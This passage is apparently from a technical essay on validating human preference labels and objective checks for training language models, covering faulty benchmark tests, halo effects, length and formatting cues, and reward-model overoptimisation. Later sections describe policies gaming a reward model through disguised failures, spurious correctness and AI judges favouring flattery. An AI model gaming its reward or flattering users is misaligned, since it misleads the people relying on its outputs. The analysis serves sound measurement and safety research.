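Tests can also misclassify code as correct or incorrect. Each SWE-bench problem comes from a fix that a real project accepted, and the benchmark uses the tests that came with the fix. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each candidate problem and removing the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and 59.4% had serious faults.

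In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution did not need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so any solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a patch that fixed three.

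The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Auditing failures is also unlikely to reveal tests that accept wrong solutions.

METR reported a much lower figure. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of 27 problems. That sample is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%. The maintainers also turned down a third of the accepted human patches, so they probably turned down some valid patches in this group too. The two results may therefore be compatible.

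A solution can also pass for the wrong reason. The tests for another problem require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to a later release of the software that had introduced the parameter, so the tests partly measured recall of training data. If a pair's responses come from different models, such a check may favour the model that was trained on the benchmark, and a rater who prefers the other response may be right.

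OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken (34.1% of the benchmark), while AI agents working with a human researcher found 200 (27.4%). They differed most over tests that check too little and so accept incomplete solutions. Engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The closer review did not cover the 445 tasks the filter passed, so the benchmark may contain more faults.

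These audits count faulty tasks, but a developer needs to know how often a check gives the wrong result. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) measures one such error rate for tests written by a language model. The researchers made small changes to working functions, such as reversing a comparison or altering a constant. The tests rejected 25,880 of the 27,958 altered functions (92.6%) and passed the other 7.4%.

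Real mistakes may be harder to catch than a reversed comparison. But some of the altered functions may still have worked, and passing those would have been correct. The 7.4% also doesn't include false rejections. The researchers kept only tests that the reference solution passed, but these tests may still reject a correct solution written differently.

FrontierCode's task writers check whether their criteria accept wrong solutions or reject valid ones. They try to pass the criteria with a deliberately incomplete solution, then write a valid solution that differs from the reference and see whether it fails. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's rate of accepting wrong solutions is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

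Answer keys contain errors too. When Chandra and colleagues first graded GPT-6 Astra on their physics problems, several of its answers appeared to be wrong. The experts who supplied those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case the corrected solution matched the model's answer. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. Two prompts left a convention unspecified, so the researchers adjusted the key to allow for different choices. The experts seem to have rechecked their solutions mainly where the model's answer differed from theirs, so they would have missed any mistake that both the model and the expert made.

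In pairwise data, a false rejection makes one of two equally correct responses look wrong. Suppose a check passes one response and rejects the other in each of 300 pairs, but in 60 of them both responses are correct and the test was too narrow. Raters choose the correct response in 90% of the other 240 pairs and split evenly on the 60, so they agree with the check on 246 of the 300 pairs, or 82%. A developer who took 82% as the raters' accuracy would underestimate it by 8 percentage points.

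### Explaining a disagreement

A developer can adapt Campbell and Fiske's explanations for low agreement between methods to a single case where a preference label and an objective check disagree. The label or the check may be wrong, the two may measure different traits, or the quality may not be a single trait. Each explanation has consequences that the developer can look for.

| Explanation | Example | Evidence for it |
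|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | A rater prefers an authoritative answer that contains a false statement | The rater changes the choice after seeing why the statement is false |
| The check is wrong | A test requires a function name that the prompt never mentions | A valid solution written differently also fails, or a fresh derivation contradicts the answer key |
| They measure different traits | A maintainer rejects untidy code that passes its tests | Both verdicts survive a recheck, and a check of the second trait predicts the label |
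| The quality is not a single trait | One programmer wants more comments in the code and another wants fewer | Competent raters still disagree after seeing the same facts, and each makes the same choice when asked again |

A rater who changes a choice after learning the check's result may just be deferring to it. The developer should show raters why an answer is wrong, such as an input on which the code fails, without telling them what the check decided. The developer could also include some pairs with a plausible but mistaken criticism to see how easily raters change their choices.

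If a strong solver disagrees with an answer key, that is a good reason to recheck the key, as the physics problems showed, but it does not establish which is right. If several solvers learned from similar data, their agreement is only slightly better evidence than one solver's answer.

Physics also provides a clear case of preference labels and objective checks measuring different traits. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark based on theoretical physics research, points out that matching a number does not establish that the argument behind it is valid. When models could use computational tools, their calculation errors fell substantially, but their conceptual errors stayed at a similar level. A rater who prefers a sound derivation with a slip in the last line may therefore be judging the reasoning correctly, even though an answer match correctly marks the final number wrong. Asking raters about the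 reasoning and the final answer separately would show whether this explains the disagreement.

Competent programmers want different things from some qualities of code. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) defines four such qualities, including how much the code is commented and how far it is divided into separate units. Neither choice affects whether the code is correct, and programmers choose according to their experience or the needs of the project. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) similarly separates preferences that have a verifiable best answer, such as correctness and security, from those that do not, such as conciseness. A program can count lines of code, but the count does not determine how many are best. If raters disagree with a line count because they think the shorter version is too terse, the developer must decide whether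 "concise" means short or short enough for a particular reader.

Where the evidence about individual pairs is inconclusive, overall error rates indicate how often the check is likely to be at fault. Suppose exactly one response in each pair is correct. Raters choose it 85% of the time, the check identifies it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.815

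or 81.5% of pairs. In 14.25% of pairs only the rater is wrong, and in 4.25% only the check is wrong. The check is therefore at fault in 23% of the disagreements, although it makes a third as many errors as the raters. In a set of 1,000 pairs, a developer who treated every disagreement as a bad label would be wrong about 42 or 43 of them.

If the developer knows the check's accuracy, the same reasoning gives an estimate of the raters' accuracy:

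rater accuracy = (agreement + check accuracy − 1) / (2 × check accuracy − 1)

If the labels and checks agree on 0.815 of pairs and the check accuracy is 0.95, the formula gives a label accuracy of 0.85. It applies only when each pair has exactly one correct response and errors in the labels are independent of errors in the checks.

### Agreement that comes from shared errors

Raters' errors are often not independent of the check's errors. Suppose the raters are still 85% accurate and the check 95%, but raters also choose the wrong response in 80% of the pairs on which the check is wrong, perhaps because both rely on the same mistaken source. Both are then wrong on 4% of pairs, only the check on 1%, and only the rater on 11%. Agreement rises from 81.5% to 88%, and the formula would give the raters' accuracy as 92% instead of 85%.

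A check built from human labels is especially likely to share their errors. Suppose a developer trains a factual-error detector on old preference labels and uses it to check new ones. If the earlier raters trusted authoritative-sounding answers, the detector has probably learned to favour them. High agreement with the new raters would then partly reflect a bias the two groups share. The same can happen with written criteria when the people who write them also label the pairs. FrontierCode's criteria are meant to reproduce maintainers' judgments, so agreement with them would be poor evidence that those same maintainers judge code well.

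Chandra and colleagues note that some experts used AI tools when solving their problems, and they mention this as a possible source of leaked answers. The tools could also introduce errors into the answer key. If a similar model made the same error, its answer would match the key and be marked correct.

Adding more judges of the same kind does not solve the problem. *OpenProblemBench* (2026), which tests AI systems on 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, cautions that its evaluators may share errors, so agreement alone is not enough to estimate their error rate. It suggests supporting their verdicts with formal proofs, constructions that a computer can run, or reproduced calculations.

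Developers may also miss shared errors if they recheck only the disagreements. In the example with shared errors, 1,000 pairs produce 120 disagreements, and the check is wrong in only 10 of them, so it would look very accurate. But it is also wrong on 40 of the 880 pairs where the raters agree with it. Rechecking a random sample of 200 agreements would find about nine of these errors. The people rechecking should not see the label or the check's result, and they should use a different method, such as running the code on new inputs or deriving the answer again.

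## Whether the labels separate one quality from another

Even when labels and checks agree without sharing errors, the agreement does not show which quality the raters responded to. Suppose exactly one response is correct in each of 1,000 pairs, and in 700 of them the correct response is also the longer one. A rater who always chose the longer response would agree with the answer match 70% of the time without checking any answers. A rater who recognised the correct answer in half the pairs and chose the longer response in the rest would agree 85% of the time, but would be right only half the time on the 300 pairs where the correct response is shorter.

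So the 85% means little until the developer has ruled out other explanations for it. Raters may have been responding to length, to a quality that tends to accompany correctness, such as a clear explanation, or to their general impression of the whole response. The developer can test for the last two with Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria, by checking whether ratings of a quality follow that quality more closely than they follow others.

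### Three experts and four qualities

The clearest matrix of this kind for machine-written text is an early one in *Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The paper analysed a public set of ratings in which three experts scored 1,700 news summaries, 100 from each of 17 systems. They rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. In the matrix, each expert counts as a separate method.

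Each correlation is a Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two sets of scores rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The 17 systems form 136 pairs, and a tau of 0.80 means that two experts ordered about 90% of them the same way. The table gives the correlations between the first expert's scores and the second's.

| | Expert 2: coherence | Expert 2: consistency | Expert 2: fluency | Expert 2: relevance |
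|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: coherence | **0.79** | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Expert 1: consistency | 0.17 | **0.74** | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Expert 1: fluency | 0.56 | 0.64 | **0.53** | 0.74 |
| Expert 1: relevance | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.38 | **0.79** |

Across all three pairs of experts, scores for the same quality correlated between 0.40 and 0.81, which is reasonable convergent evidence. The discriminant evidence is weaker, because a single expert's scores for coherence and relevance correlated almost as strongly (0.65 to 0.71) as different experts' scores for coherence (0.69 to 0.81). Xiao and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been rating the same underlying characteristic when they scored coherence and relevance.

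They single out coherence and relevance, but the first expert's fluency scores do worse, correlating 0.74 with the second expert's relevance scores and only 0.53 with that expert's fluency scores. The systems may have differed too little in fluency. In *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the ratings, 12 of the 17 systems have an average fluency between 4.79 and 4.94 out of 5, so their order depends on tiny differences.

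The small number of systems also limits what anyone can conclude. With 17 systems, tau has a standard error of about 0.18 when the two sets of scores are unrelated. The error is smaller when the scores are strongly related, but still much larger than a gap like the one between 0.65 and 0.69. The 1,700 summaries make each system's average more precise, but they don't increase the number of systems. Systems that write coherent summaries may also be better at choosing what to include, in which case some of the correlation between the two qualities is real.

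Xiao and colleagues also fitted a factor model to the twelve sets of ratings, in which each rating could depend only on the quality it was meant to measure. The model fitted well by the usual indices, which they take as support for four separate factors. But the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, while no other pair exceeded 0.68. Both results can hold because two factors can be statistically distinguishable and still be highly correlated.

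The model had no factors for individual experts, so the fit would probably have been worse if one expert's general impression had influenced all of that expert's ratings. The good fit therefore suggests that such effects were modest. An impression shared by all three experts, or a real association between the qualities, would raise the correlations between factors without worsening the fit. Telling these two explanations apart would require a different kind of method, because all three methods here were people with the same instructions.

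The experts were not fully independent either. After a first round, they could see one another's scores while they rechecked any that were more than two points apart. *SummEval* reports that this raised their agreement from 0.41 to 0.71 on a measure that corrects for chance. Some of the agreement in the matrix therefore comes from the rechecking.

Crowdworkers, who are more like the people who supply many preference labels, seem to have separated the qualities less well than the experts did. Five crowdworkers scored each summary. One summary contained the phrase "caught on camera camera camera" but no factual errors. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. The crowdworkers gave it 2.8 and 3.2, and their average scores for the other two qualities fell within that range. *SummEval* suggests that a summary's overall quality may have biased the crowdworkers' separate scores,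 which is a halo effect.

Yet the crowdworkers agreed with one another slightly more (0.49) than the experts did in their first round. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. A developer who looked only at agreement within each group would have had no reason to prefer the experts.

Developers have since used these expert ratings to validate AI judges. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that agreement with human ratings proves little if the ratings are not valid. The matrix gives some support to their objection. When Xiao and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge with a prompt written for coherence, its scores correlated 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings but 0.75 with both their fluency and relevance ratings.

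### The size of a halo depends on the calculation

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) shows how much the estimated size of a halo effect can depend on the method. The study compared AI judges with trained human raters of student essays, and Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

The measure of halo uses a statistical model that predicts each sub-score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. If a rater's residuals for different criteria tend to be high or low together, the rater is treating the criteria as more alike than the model predicts. The average correlation among the residuals is the estimate of halo.

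In the registered comparison, the AI judges had an average halo of 0.264 and the human raters 0.148. But the AI figure came from Portuguese essays scored on five competencies, while the human figure came from English essays scored on other traits. Sunkavalli then had the AI judges score the English essays on the same traits as the human raters and fitted one model to everyone's scores. In this comparison, the AI judges had less halo than the human raters. The median AI halo was 0.19 in one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters, and 0.37 in the other set, against 0.53 and 0.59.

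The raters' estimated halo was between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model used only human scores, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also used the AI judges' scores, even though the human scores were the same in both analyses. A likely reason is that, with human scores alone, the model counts a general impression that lifts all of an essay's sub-scores as higher quality, which removes it from the residuals. Adding eleven AI judges changes the estimate of quality, and the same impression then appears as a departure from it. The raters' unadjusted trait scores correlated even more highly, at 0.54 to 0.74, but part of that correlation comes from real differences in essay quality.

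Sunkavalli regards the comparison between people and AI judges as unresolved, so a halo estimate from one study is a poor benchmark for another study's raters. For preference data, the correlations among the objective checks are a more direct baseline, although its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the checks.

Sunkavalli also had six AI judges score each competency in a separate request instead of all five at once. Their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges. A developer could adapt this for people by having each rater judge a whole batch of pairs for correctness before returning to the same pairs for concision. The benefit might be smaller because people, unlike a model given separate requests, remember what they have read.

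### What surface form can predict

Raters may also respond to features that nobody asked them to judge. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a program could predict labels from surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting, short sequences of characters and the number of hedging words. The predictors had no information about whether an answer was right. They report that these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, where guessing would reproduce 50%. The range comes from only four of the sets, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains no pairwise comparisons in the form they used.

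| Label set | Origin of the labels | Labels reproduced from surface form |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |

Only the MT-Bench figure concerns human votes. In the other three sets, the label follows from how the developers built each pair, for example by matching a correct answer with a deliberately flawed one.

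RewardBench shows how hard it is to remove a cue. According to Chen and colleagues, its developers required preferred responses to be no longer than rejected ones, so that a reward model could not score well by favouring length. The constraint evidently did not hold for every pair, since the preferred response is longer in 40.3% of them. But always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time, so the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it. RM-Bench, the least predictable set, pairs responses at three levels of style so that style varies independently of quality.

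Good answers may differ in form from bad ones, so the MT-Bench figure doesn't show that voters chose by surface form. A complete proof is usually longer than a failed attempt, and a model that reasons well may also format well. In the example of 1,000 pairs, the rule "choose the longer response" would match 70% of the labels from a rater who never made a mistake. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the MT-Bench figure reflects a real preference for length or some other link between form and label.

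The developer can use an objective check to compare how well length predicts the labels with how well it predicts the check's verdicts. For the rater who recognises half the correct answers and otherwise picks the longer response, length predicts 85% of the labels but only 70% of the verdicts. The difference suggests that something connected with length, other than correctness, influences the rater. This could be a legitimate quality that the check misses, such as completeness.

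Raters may also be biased by a surface cue that appears to have little effect on their labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and politeness each have limited influence in a preference dataset where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But most pairs in the dataset differ little in length, so raters had few chances to show a length bias. Opposing biases can also cancel out, for example if raters prefer long explanations but short factual answers.

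### Length, formatting, flattery and confidence

Removing a cue completely may also remove information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes earlier work in which balancing the lengths of training pairs made reward depend less on length but also lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. The model's failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response, presumably in some cases because they wanted the extra detail. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares language models, makes a similar point about the site's votes. Some users may judge by length, tone or formatting without reading both responses carefully, while others may simply like a particular style, and the votes alone do not distinguish the two groups.

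Flattery shows why a feature needs to be interpreted in context. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to score how far each response agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user was 10.6 percentage points higher than the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

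Many of the users were right, so raters who preferred agreement may have been rewarding accuracy rather than flattery. For valid factual claims, the difference was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. Claims that called for correction are better evidence of a taste for flattery, and for these the results differ across datasets. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the three projects recruited different people and asked for different kinds of judgment, so a finding about flattery in one dataset may not hold in another.

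All of these comparisons use unedited responses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, also edited responses and asked people to choose between the versions. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to strengthen one feature, such as technical jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because GPT-4o had produced both versions, people were less likely to react to traces of the rewriting itself. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority determined which version was preferred.

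In a sample of existing preference data, responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. But when jargon was the intended difference between the two responses, people chose the version with jargon only 20.9% of the time. Expert answers may contain more technical terms, so jargon could accompany quality in existing data even though most readers dislike it. The prompts and raters also differed between the two samples, which could explain some of the gap.

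People chose the longer version in 33.7% of the edited pairs, so they mostly disliked padding. This is compatible with a preference for longer answers in ordinary data, where the extra length often carries extra content. People favoured list formatting in both kinds of data. The structured response won 65.5% of the existing comparisons in which only one response was structured, and people also strongly favoured it in the edited pairs. People chose the more flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time.

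There is less evidence on confidence. Hosking and colleagues found that an authoritative style made crowdworkers miss more factual errors, but the models wrote new answers in each style, so the content could also have changed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) edits human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference to make the tone more assertive while trying to preserve quality. It uses the edited pairs to test AI judges, but a developer could also show such pairs to people.

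### Changing one quality at a time

The jargon result shows why an intervention is the stronger test. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's *Measuring the Mind* (2005) treats validity as a claim about a causal relation between an attribute and a score. Borsboom and colleagues argue that a test measures an attribute only if differences in the attribute produce differences in the score. By this standard, the labels of a rater who always picks the longer response do not measure correctness, however often the longer response is correct, because correcting or spoiling an answer would not change the rater's choice.

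Chen and colleagues turn this idea into two rates. A judge first assesses the original text and then an edited version.

invariance = share of edits that preserve the quality after which the judgment stays the same

sensitivity = share of edits that change the quality after which the judgment changes

A developer needs both invariance and sensitivity. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that reacts to every edit has an invariance of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two rates would give each of these useless judges a score of 0.5.

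Chen and colleagues applied the test to AI judges of whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits made a claim go further. For example, one edit to "the method may improve performance in this basin" widens the scope to "all basins", and another strengthens the commitment by removing "may". Other edits, which should make no difference, changed the formatting, clause order or formality. Three people checked the edits without knowing which version was the original, and Chen and colleagues kept those where the majority's judgment matched the intended effect.

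The seven AI judges had an average invariance of 0.945 and an average sensitivity of 0.319. They rarely reacted to changes in form, but they missed about two-thirds of the changes that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, 0.093. All seven detected wider scope more often than stronger commitment; the average was 0.383 for scope and 0.262 for commitment.

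The low sensitivity is partly due to how Chen and colleagues set up the comparison. Each judge gave graded scores, and the researchers chose how large a difference counted as a changed verdict, requiring an invariance of at least 0.90. A looser threshold would have raised sensitivity but also produced more false reactions. Most of the judges were also small or inexpensive models, and the strongest current models may do better.

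The 0.945 does not cover length, the cue that developers worry about most. Chen and colleagues had planned to include edits that padded a sentence or added detail, but the human checkers could not agree whether these left the claim unchanged. Early padding used phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something the evidence never stated. Even after Chen and colleagues filtered out such phrases, one checker in three thought describing something more precisely changed the claim.

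None of this gives the two rates for human raters. People decided which edits counted, so their agreement with those decisions doesn't measure their sensitivity. Raters who compare whole responses also have a different task, so they would need their own test.

Preference labels suit such a test because each pair already contains a contrast. In the earlier pair, response A gives the correct answer, 210, in three sentences, and response B gives 205 in one. Swapping the two numbers makes B correct and barely changes the length or style of either response, so a rater asked which response is more correct should switch from A to B. Shortening A to one sentence in the original pair, while keeping 210, should not change the rater's choice of A. Where objective checks exist, a program can confirm that each edit changed the intended quality and no other measured quality, so the developer needs fewer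 human checkers.

Raters sometimes change their choice even when a pair is unedited, so the test needs unedited repeats as a control. Suppose raters switch on 15% of unedited pairs, 20% of pairs with a change of form and 70% of pairs with exchanged answers. The raw invariance to changes of form is 0.80, but these changes account for only about 5 of the 20 percentage points of switching, and ordinary inconsistency accounts for the rest. Exchanging the answers accounts for about 55 points. If the same raters see both versions of a pair, they should see them in different sessions, because a rater who notices the edit may guess its purpose. The developer can avoid this problem by randomly assigning the versions to different raters and comparing how often each group chose A.

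The same method can help explain the failure in the invented matrix, where ratings of correctness followed the constraint checker as closely as they followed the answer match. The developer could edit a response so that it breaks the one-sentence rule but still gives the same answer. If its correctness rating falls, the broken instruction is affecting how raters judge correctness. The developer could then repeat the test with a clearer definition of correctness to help show why, because a clearer definition should remove a misunderstanding more easily than a halo effect.

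An edit can change more than one thing. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of a lengthened response, "strengthens muscles" becomes "muscular fortification through resistance training", which is longer but also more technical. People who rejected that version may have disliked the vocabulary rather than the length. Swapping final answers has a similar weakness in longer solutions. If the working still leads to 210 but the last line reads 205, a rater can spot the contradiction without knowing how to solve the problem. To avoid this, the developer can put the mistake in an early step and carry it through to the end, so that the wrong solution is as coherent as the correct one.

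## Whether agreement before training carries over to the trained model

Suppose the labels pass every test so far, so that raters repeat their choices, agree with accurate checks, and change their choices after edits to the quality in question but not after edits to style. The developer then knows how people choose between certain pairs of responses, but this may not predict how a model trained on those choices will behave, for three reasons. Raters may judge less well on tasks that have no check. The reward model may learn something other than what the raters responded to. The policy may write responses unlike any that the raters saw.

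### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Labels matter most for open-ended requests, where no check can confirm them. A developer can validate labels only on tasks with an objective check, where they matter least because the developer can train on the check itself. The developer then has to extrapolate from those tasks to open-ended requests.

The same people judge both kinds of task, but the tasks differ in how easy they are to judge. A task usually has an answer key because somebody could work out the answer, and a rater can often check it too, for instance by substituting a solution back into an equation. Nobody has a comparable way to check advice about a family quarrel, so agreement on checkable tasks may overstate the quality of the labels on other tasks. It could also understate their quality, since most people are probably better judges of tone than of long proofs.

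Even among fields where answers can be checked, a reward model can be accurate in one and inaccurate in another. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. In part of it, a program marks 32 responses from one language model to the same prompt as correct or incorrect, and the benchmark measures how often a reward model scores a correct response above an incorrect one. InternLM2-7B-Reward did so in 73% of pairs in mathematics but only 44% in programming, which is worse than guessing. The figures for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B were 68% and 74%.

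Across the nine reward models that Frick and colleagues studied most closely, accuracy in mathematics correlates with accuracy in programming at only about 0.16. Nine models are too few to rule out a much stronger correlation, and human raters may carry a skill from one field to another more easily than reward models do. Still, mathematics and programming both have definite answers, so extending a result from mathematics to fiction or personal advice is a larger extrapolation than extending it to programming.

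A developer can roughly estimate the risk by validating the raters in two checkable fields and testing how well the result predicts their accuracy in a third. Experts with plenty of time could also settle a small sample of questions that ordinary raters cannot verify. Neither method helps with qualities such as kindness, for which even experts have no definite answer.

### From the labels to the reward model

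A reward model can be invalid even if it was trained on valid labels. Suppose raters always choose the correct response, and the correct response is also the longer one in 95% of the pairs. The answer match agrees with every label, and edited pairs confirm that the raters ignore length. But a reward model that had learned only to count words would reproduce 95% of the labels, including labels it had never seen. It would prefer a wrong answer whenever that answer was longer. The previous tests could not reveal this because they examined only the raters.

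A high correlation between labels and checks, followed by a high correlation between reward scores and labels, does not imply a high correlation between reward scores and checks. If the first two correlations are a and b, the third can be anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²) × (1 − b²))

When a and b are both 0.70, the correlation between the reward scores and the checks can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1, so the developer has to compare the two directly. An easy way to do this is to add the reward model to the matrix as another method.

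Even that comparison may miss differences that appear only in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that write out their reasons before choosing a response. The two were almost equally accurate at predicting labels on three test sets. Lai and colleagues then used each to train the same small policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average performance on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the reward model, but collapsed when RRM-32B was.

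To explain the difference, they examined the reasons behind reward models' choices. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One reply is better because it is sympathetic, but a reward model picks it for its bulleted list. They call making the right choice for the wrong reason spurious correctness, and they measured how often it occurred among the choices that matched the label.

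| Test set | Labels predicted: Qwen3-14B | Labels predicted: RRM-32B | Spurious: Qwen3-14B | Spurious: RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The contrast is consistent with RRM-32B having learned cues that a policy could exploit, but it involves only two reward models, which also differ in other respects. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasons and judged whether each reward model's reasons matched them, so "spurious" here means "unlike Gemini's explanation". A reward model's written reasons may also differ from the actual causes of its choices, as the experiment with swapped responses showed for people. Whatever caused the collapse, two reward models that agreed with the labels equally well had opposite effects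 on the policy.

### Choosing the response with the highest score

Training changes which responses the policy writes, so a correlation measured on the old responses may not hold for the new ones. An invented example shows that the correlation can change a lot even when the labels are excellent.

For 99.9% of the responses that a policy writes, true quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The label score equals the true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 0.1% are bad responses that look superb, perhaps confident proofs with a well-hidden error. Their label score is 6 and their true quality is −3. Over all responses, the covariance of score and quality is 0.981, and their variances are 1.285 and 1.008, so

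correlation = 0.981 / √(1.285 × 1.008) ≈ 0.86

Differences between two randomly chosen responses have the same correlation, so a matrix built on pairs would also show 0.86, and a developer would reasonably be satisfied with it. A sample of 500 pairs contains 1,000 responses. On average, one of these is a disguised failure, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none.

The simplest way to optimise against a score is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. With ten responses, the chance that none is a disguised failure is 0.999¹⁰, or 0.990. The highest score among ten ordinary responses averages 1.72. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in ordinary scores, so the expected quality of that response is 80% of 1.72, or 1.376. The mean quality of the chosen response is then

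0.990 × 1.376 + 0.010 × (−3) ≈ 1.33

With 1,000 responses, the best ordinary one has an expected quality of 2.90, but the batch contains a disguised failure 63.2% of the time, and the failure always wins:

0.368 × 2.90 + 0.632 × (−3) ≈ −0.83

| Responses to choose from | Chance of choosing a disguised failure | Mean score | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.76 | 1.33 |
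| 100 | 9.5% | 3.11 | 1.74 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.13 | −0.83 |

True quality peaks at about 1.78, when the developer chooses from around 65 responses. Beyond about 650, picking a response at random would be better. The mean score keeps rising throughout, so the developer can't detect the decline from it. If the developer remeasured the correlation between score and quality using the highest-scoring response from each of many batches of 1,000, it would be about −0.96.

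A smaller average error would not remove the problem, because the average weights each error by how common it is among the original responses, while optimisation selects for errors that raise the score. The average gap between score and quality is already only 0.41, and the disguised failures contribute 0.009 of that. If they were a hundred times rarer, their effect on the average would be negligible, but choosing from 100,000 responses would select one just as often as choosing from 1,000 does now.

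The example depends on the failures having very high scores. If their label score were 1 instead of 6, they would seldom score highest and would do little harm. A developer therefore needs to know what the highest-scoring responses are like, and can learn little about them from a correlation over ordinary responses.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses instead. They trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as true quality.

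They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. Two simple formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gain in quality = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in quality = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

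Random noise in the labels cannot explain the fall in quality. If scores equal quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then a higher score always means a higher expected quality, as it does for the ordinary responses in the invented example. Choosing higher-scoring responses therefore improves expected quality, though by less than the scores indicate. Gao and colleagues think that quality fell mainly because optimisation led the policy to produce responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

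With more labels, the policy's quality peaked higher and fell less afterward, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not improve the policy's quality at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The experiment uses the same stand-in for people to produce the labels and to judge quality, so it shows only what happens when a reward model departs from its labels. If the labels also depart from what people want, that adds further error.

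Training without a reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that fit the policy directly to the labels, and found that the formula used for reinforcement learning also described how the policy's win rate changed with distance from the starting model. GPT-4 judged the wins, so this experiment also lacks an independent measure of quality.

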